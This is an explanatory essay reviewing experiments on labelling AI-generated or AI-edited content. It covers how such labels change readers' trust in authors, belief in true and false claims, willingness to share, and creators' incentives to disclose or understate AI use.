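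The full text is now more than 40 words, too long to put beside a headline. A shorter version could read: "Written by the author, then reworded by AI, which also added one figure. Supported (90–100% sure)." It can link to the number of sentences, the drafts the editor compared and the note about the argument. Readers who don't follow the link still learn who wrote the article, what AI changed and how sure the newspaper is.

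Before using the new label, the newspaper should show it to some readers who had no part in writing it and ask them questions with known answers: who wrote the first draft, what AI added, how sure the newspaper is, and whether the label means the argument is sound. If many of these readers think that AI wrote the article, the wording has failed, even if they all call it clear.

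## How labels change trust, belief and disclosure

Readers who understand a label may still draw the wrong conclusions from it. They may think less of an honest author, disbelieve a true report or trust an unlabelled picture too much. Authors who expect to lose trust by disclosing their use of AI have a reason not to disclose it.

### Does the degree of AI involvement matter?

Nakano and colleagues tested eleven stated levels of AI involvement, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, on 261 people in Japan. Each participant read four short texts, such as a campaign speech, an encyclopedia entry or a letter to a friend in hospital, and rated the imaginary author. The researchers then told them that a certain percentage of the text "was generated or edited by AI", highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. AI had actually written all the texts, and the researchers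 chose the highlighted sentences at random, so differences in the writing can't explain the results.

As the percentage of AI involvement on the label rose, readers gave the author lower ratings for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and had less wish to meet the author again. The drop was largest for personal letters and emails, whose writers lost 2 points more on trustworthiness, on a scale from −18 to 18, than writers of descriptive texts. Readers who said they knew a lot about AI tended to be more lenient. But the percentage, the kind of text and the reader's knowledge of AI together explain only about a fifth of the variation in trust, so one reader's reaction is hard to predict.

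The analysis can't show whether trust drops suddenly at the first mention of AI, because the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings. They have 90 ratings for each level, so they could check by comparing the averages at 0 and 10 percent. The participants' comments suggest a gradual change with some exceptions. About two-thirds of the comments that AI's role was appropriate concerned texts with less than 50 percent AI, and three-quarters of the complaints about too little human effort concerned texts with 50 percent or more. However, one reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter that was supposedly only 10 percent AI.

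Some readers thought better of the author after learning that the AI share was 0 percent, so a "no AI content" label may benefit a writer. But the participants answered the same questions twice with only the disclosure in between, which probably made them pay more attention to AI than ordinary readers would.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, also found signs that the degree of AI involvement matters. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the label made people more sceptical of headlines and less willing to share them, even if the headlines were true. The second experiment varied the definition of "AI-generated", and scepticism appeared under a strong definition, in which AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article. The participants' own answers suggest that the writing mattered more than the choice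 of topic.

Pictures may follow the same pattern. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a prototype social media feed with detailed AI credits on 15 viewers in the United States. On a five-point scale, the viewers rated the credibility of a fully AI-generated picture at 1.53 on average, a partly generated one at 2.33 and one made without AI at 4.27. The pictures also differed in content, so this comparison is only suggestive.

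A percentage is still not a good label, because it doesn't show how much AI's changes matter. Nakano and colleagues recommend replacing it with a description of what AI did, but they didn't test whether a description would reduce trust in the author less than a percentage does.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

A *process label* explains how content was made, and a *harm label* warns that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers had found misleading, such as Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task, and then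 rated how much they believed its claim.

Every label reduced belief. In the October experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. The difference between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" was statistically significant, but the difference between "AI-generated" and "false" could be due to chance. In December, a label that both named the process and gave the warning lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

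The label "AI-generated" had no clear effect on people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment. In the October experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI reduced willingness to share. In December, the effects on sharing were smaller for all labels, and many were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The evidence that harm labels reduce sharing is therefore weaker than the evidence that they reduce belief. People also share posts because they find them funny or personally relevant, which may explain why a label can reduce belief in a post without reducing willingness to share it.

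Other experiments found no effect on belief. In two online experiments with political images, described in *It Works When It Works*, labels made people think that a person had been less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had made it, but didn't change how true the image seemed or whether people intended to engage with it. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels convinced people that AI had generated or edited the content, but how much they trusted a label depended on its design.

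Labels seem to affect responses to arguments even less than responses to images. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people*, reports that the messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels.

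One explanation is that a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a news picture is evidence only if a camera took it. Therefore, a newspaper should not expect an "AI-altered" label on an opinion article to make readers more critical of the argument.

### What labels do to unlabelled content

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI images, so any loss of belief in their experiments was a gain in accuracy. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, also included true claims and human-made images. In April 2025 they showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the European Union. Twelve posts had human-made images and twelve had AI images, and in each group six claims were true and six were false. Participants judged whether each claim was true.

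The control group saw no labels. The second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image. In the third group, one in three labels was wrong, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one. The table compares both labelled groups with the control group. The changes in odds are calculated from the rounded figures in the published statistical model.

| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed | Odds of a right answer |
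|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More people rejected the claim | About a quarter higher |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed the claim | About a fifth lower |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer people rejected the claim | About a seventh lower |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change | About the same |

These effects are small. For false claims with AI images, people were right 84.9 percent of the time if the image had a label and 82.1 percent if it didn't. But overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have used the label as a quick sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

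One common kind of misinformation is a false claim with a human-made image, such as an invented caption on a real photograph. AI labels in a feed can make such claims more believable, even when every label is correct. Readers may assume that the platform has checked whatever it leaves unlabelled, or they may focus on AI and forget about older forms of deception. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

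Altay and Gilardi, however, looked for a similar effect on unlabelled headlines and found none, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out. Pictures may differ from text, but nobody has yet tested both in one experiment. The result for true claims with AI images is also limited, because the researchers couldn't find enough real posts of this kind and instead rewrote the captions of misleading posts to make them true.

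Platforms leave a lot of AI content unlabelled. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which the platforms labelled 61 percent of test uploads that carried standard signs of AI origin. Only 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts had identified in sensitive areas had a platform label. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* treats partial labelling as unavoidable because nobody can label all AI media.

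Many people already seem to suspect that some AI images go unlabelled. Among participants who had seen only correct labels, 67 percent said they had noticed AI images without one, although the question may have prompted that answer. Even so, 76 percent of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

### What an "unknown" label might do

If readers take a missing label as a sign of truth, a publisher could mark unchecked items "unknown". Nobody seems to have tested that label. The closest evidence comes from *The paradox of AI content labeling* by Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), who showed 371 people short videos about AI in an imitation of the Chinese video site Bilibili. The videos had no label, "Content generated by AI" or "Suspected AI, please verify". Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate statements about avoiding such content.

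Average avoidance was 3.37 without a label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with "suspected". The difference between no label and the clear label could be due to chance, but "suspected" led to significantly more avoidance than no label (a medium-sized effect of 0.57 standard deviations) and the clear label (a smaller effect of 0.32). A second experiment with 389 people, set in an imitation of TikTok, also found more avoidance with the ambiguous label. People who felt more confused or uncomfortable reported more avoidance, and the researchers argue that scrolling on is the easiest way to end that discomfort.

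This is a warning for Chinese platforms, which must label some content as "suspected" AI. It applies less directly to "unknown" labels. The tested label expresses a suspicion and gives the viewer a task, while "Origin unknown: we found no record of how this was made" does neither. An "unknown" label may still put people off. If an archive puts it on thousands of genuine old photographs, they could look dubious, and readers who see it on almost everything will probably stop noticing it.

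A sensible compromise is to label items "unknown" only if somebody has examined them, and to explain once, at the top of the page or feed, that nobody has checked the unlabelled items. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with true and false claims and adding two groups. One would see "not checked for AI" on every unlabelled image, and the other would see a single notice above the feed. The wording works if people reject more false claims with human-made images and don't reject more true ones.

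### When readers and writers want disclosure

Any label based on a declaration depends on makers thinking that they have something to declare. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people in the United States to imagine that they were either the reader or the writer of a text. The description varied in purpose and in four features of the writing process:

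- whether the writer could have produced similar work without AI
- how much effort the writer made
- how closely the writer steered the AI
- how much of the AI's wording went directly into the text

Each participant then decided whether the writer needed to disclose the AI use.

People in the reader's role were more likely to want disclosure than people in the writer's role. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the gap comes from the role and not from differences between people who write and people who read. Both groups wanted disclosure more when the writer couldn't have done the work alone and when the AI's words went directly into the text. Neither effort nor the text's purpose (to teach, to entertain or to help someone assess the writer) made a clear difference.

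The gap between readers and writers was larger when AI led the work. If 80 percent of readers want disclosure of a text for which the writer let AI take the lead, and the other three features are at their low level, the study's model implies that only about 45 percent of writers want it. Under the same assumptions, if the writer steered the AI closely, about 54 percent of readers and 53 percent of writers want disclosure.

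So writers feel the least need to disclose when readers most want them to. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers take too much credit for the result, or hardly notice an AI tool built into their software. A publisher can avoid both problems by asking factual questions, such as "Did AI write the first draft?", and letting an editor decide whether the answer calls for a label.

### What creators disclosed in a test

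In LeeYouk's prototype, a creator who uploads a picture chooses an AI technique from a list. They can also add the purpose, model, prompt and source image, and mark the region that AI changed. A detector then checks the picture for AI use, and the creator's profile shows what share of their AI posts they disclosed.

Fifteen American creators tried the labelling system while playing a magazine editor covering a conflict between the United States and Iran. Each picture they received came with a description of how it was made. For a completely AI-generated picture of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", which fits. Two chose "scene extension" and two "visual enhancement", which both suggest that the picture was based on a real one. Six creators marked nearly the whole picture as AI-generated, three marked only part of it, and six marked nothing. One creator chose "audio cleanup" for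 all three uploads, although they were still pictures.

These were probably mistakes, since nobody had anything to gain by lying. But a reader sees the same false label whether the creator misunderstood the options or meant to deceive. Adding fields creates more chances for error, and a completed form can look more trustworthy than an empty one even when its details are wrong.

Eleven of the 15 creators believed that the effort of disclosing would add credibility. But in 26 of their 135 ratings, the 15 viewers were comfortable with the disclosure and had little trust in the picture. That is a reasonable response to an honestly labelled picture of an event that never happened. An honest creator can instead hope to gain trust in later posts, and 14 of the viewers said that a creator's disclosure record had influenced how far they trusted a post.

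### Why honest makers may lose

LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. If readers react the same way and seldom discover undisclosed AI use, they will trust honest makers less than makers who used just as much AI and didn't disclose it.

Finer grades could reduce this penalty. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed before building the prototype had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but hadn't disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. A label that names the small change removes that reason for not disclosing it, and the Japanese ratings suggest that readers penalise a small AI share less than a large one.

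On the other hand, finer grades make it easier for someone who relied heavily on AI to understate its role. As LeeYouk warns, someone could disclose that AI removed one object from a picture and conceal that it had generated the whole picture. They would even look candid, and a detector wouldn't expose the lie, because its finding that AI was involved would agree with the declaration.

An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose the label "AI-generated" lowers trust in a maker by 10 units. In a graded scheme, "AI-made" also lowers it by 10, but "AI-altered" lowers it by only 4. Being caught with a false label reduces it by another 50. The chance of being caught is 15 percent for hiding AI changes to a human draft, 40 percent for hiding that AI made everything, and 5 percent for labeling AI-made work "AI-altered".

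| What happened | Scheme | Cost of the honest label | Expected cost of the best false label | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI altered a human draft | Two-way | 10 | No label: 7.5 | Hide it |
| AI altered a human draft | Graded | 4 | No label: 7.5 | Be honest |
| AI made everything | Two-way | 10 | No label: 20 | Be honest |
| AI made everything | Graded | 10 | "AI-altered": 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | Understate it |

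The graded scheme gives people who used a little AI a reason to be honest about it, but removes that reason for people who used a lot. Checking the middle grades would fix this. In this example, makers no longer gain by understating their AI use once the chance of being caught rises above 12 percent. A publisher could exceed that threshold by asking one in seven makers who declare "AI-altered" for their drafts, if the drafts expose false claims.

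A publisher can also penalize writers for not disclosing AI use. Fang and colleagues mention that the publishing platform Medium limits the distribution and earnings of undisclosed AI writing. This works only if the platform can identify such writing without penalizing people who used no AI.

It is still uncertain whether finer grades reduce the penalty. According to LeeYouk's summary of a study by Prajod and colleagues, detailed disclosures in news articles led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and willingness to subscribe, although they had said they preferred detail. Those disclosures covered human oversight and accountability as well as AI's tasks, so they were much longer than a grade. Readers may take a long notice as a sign that there is a lot to worry about. A short grade with a link to the details could avoid this, but this needs testing.

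The reason for using AI can also matter. In a study by Li and Lu that LeeYouk also cites, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. They still trusted the publisher less than when it used photographs.

### Stated intentions and real behaviour

Most of these experiments recorded what people said they would do. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people about sharing but didn't observe whether they shared anything, and participants in the Bilibili study said they wanted to avoid videos they had just watched to the end. Fang and colleagues measured opinions about disclosure, but people may support disclosure more than they practise it because they like to appear honest. The true-or-false answers that Höltervennhoff and colleagues collected are better evidence because participants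 were judging claims, not predicting their own behaviour. But people told to look for false claims read more carefully than people scrolling through a feed.

The limited evidence on actual disclosure suggests that it falls short of what readers say they want. Fang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 6,000 news readers in which almost 94 percent wanted journalists to disclose AI use. But when Russell and colleagues checked flagged newspaper articles, they found that almost none disclosed AI use.

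The results may not hold in other countries. Most participants lived in the United States or Europe, and the Japanese and Chinese-platform studies asked different questions, so comparing them with the other studies doesn't show how cultures differ. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* mentions a survey by Epstein and colleagues in which Americans felt negatively about people who post AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians felt positively. Reactions may also soften as AI becomes more familiar. The process and harm labels were tested in 2023, when many Americans had never used a generative AI tool.

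A platform or newspaper could replace much of this guesswork by running a field experiment. It could show random groups of readers different wordings of the same accurate label and count how many finish the article, share it or open the evidence. To measure the effect on contributors, it could offer some a two-way form and others a graded one, ask a random sample from each group for their drafts, and compare how often the declarations were true.
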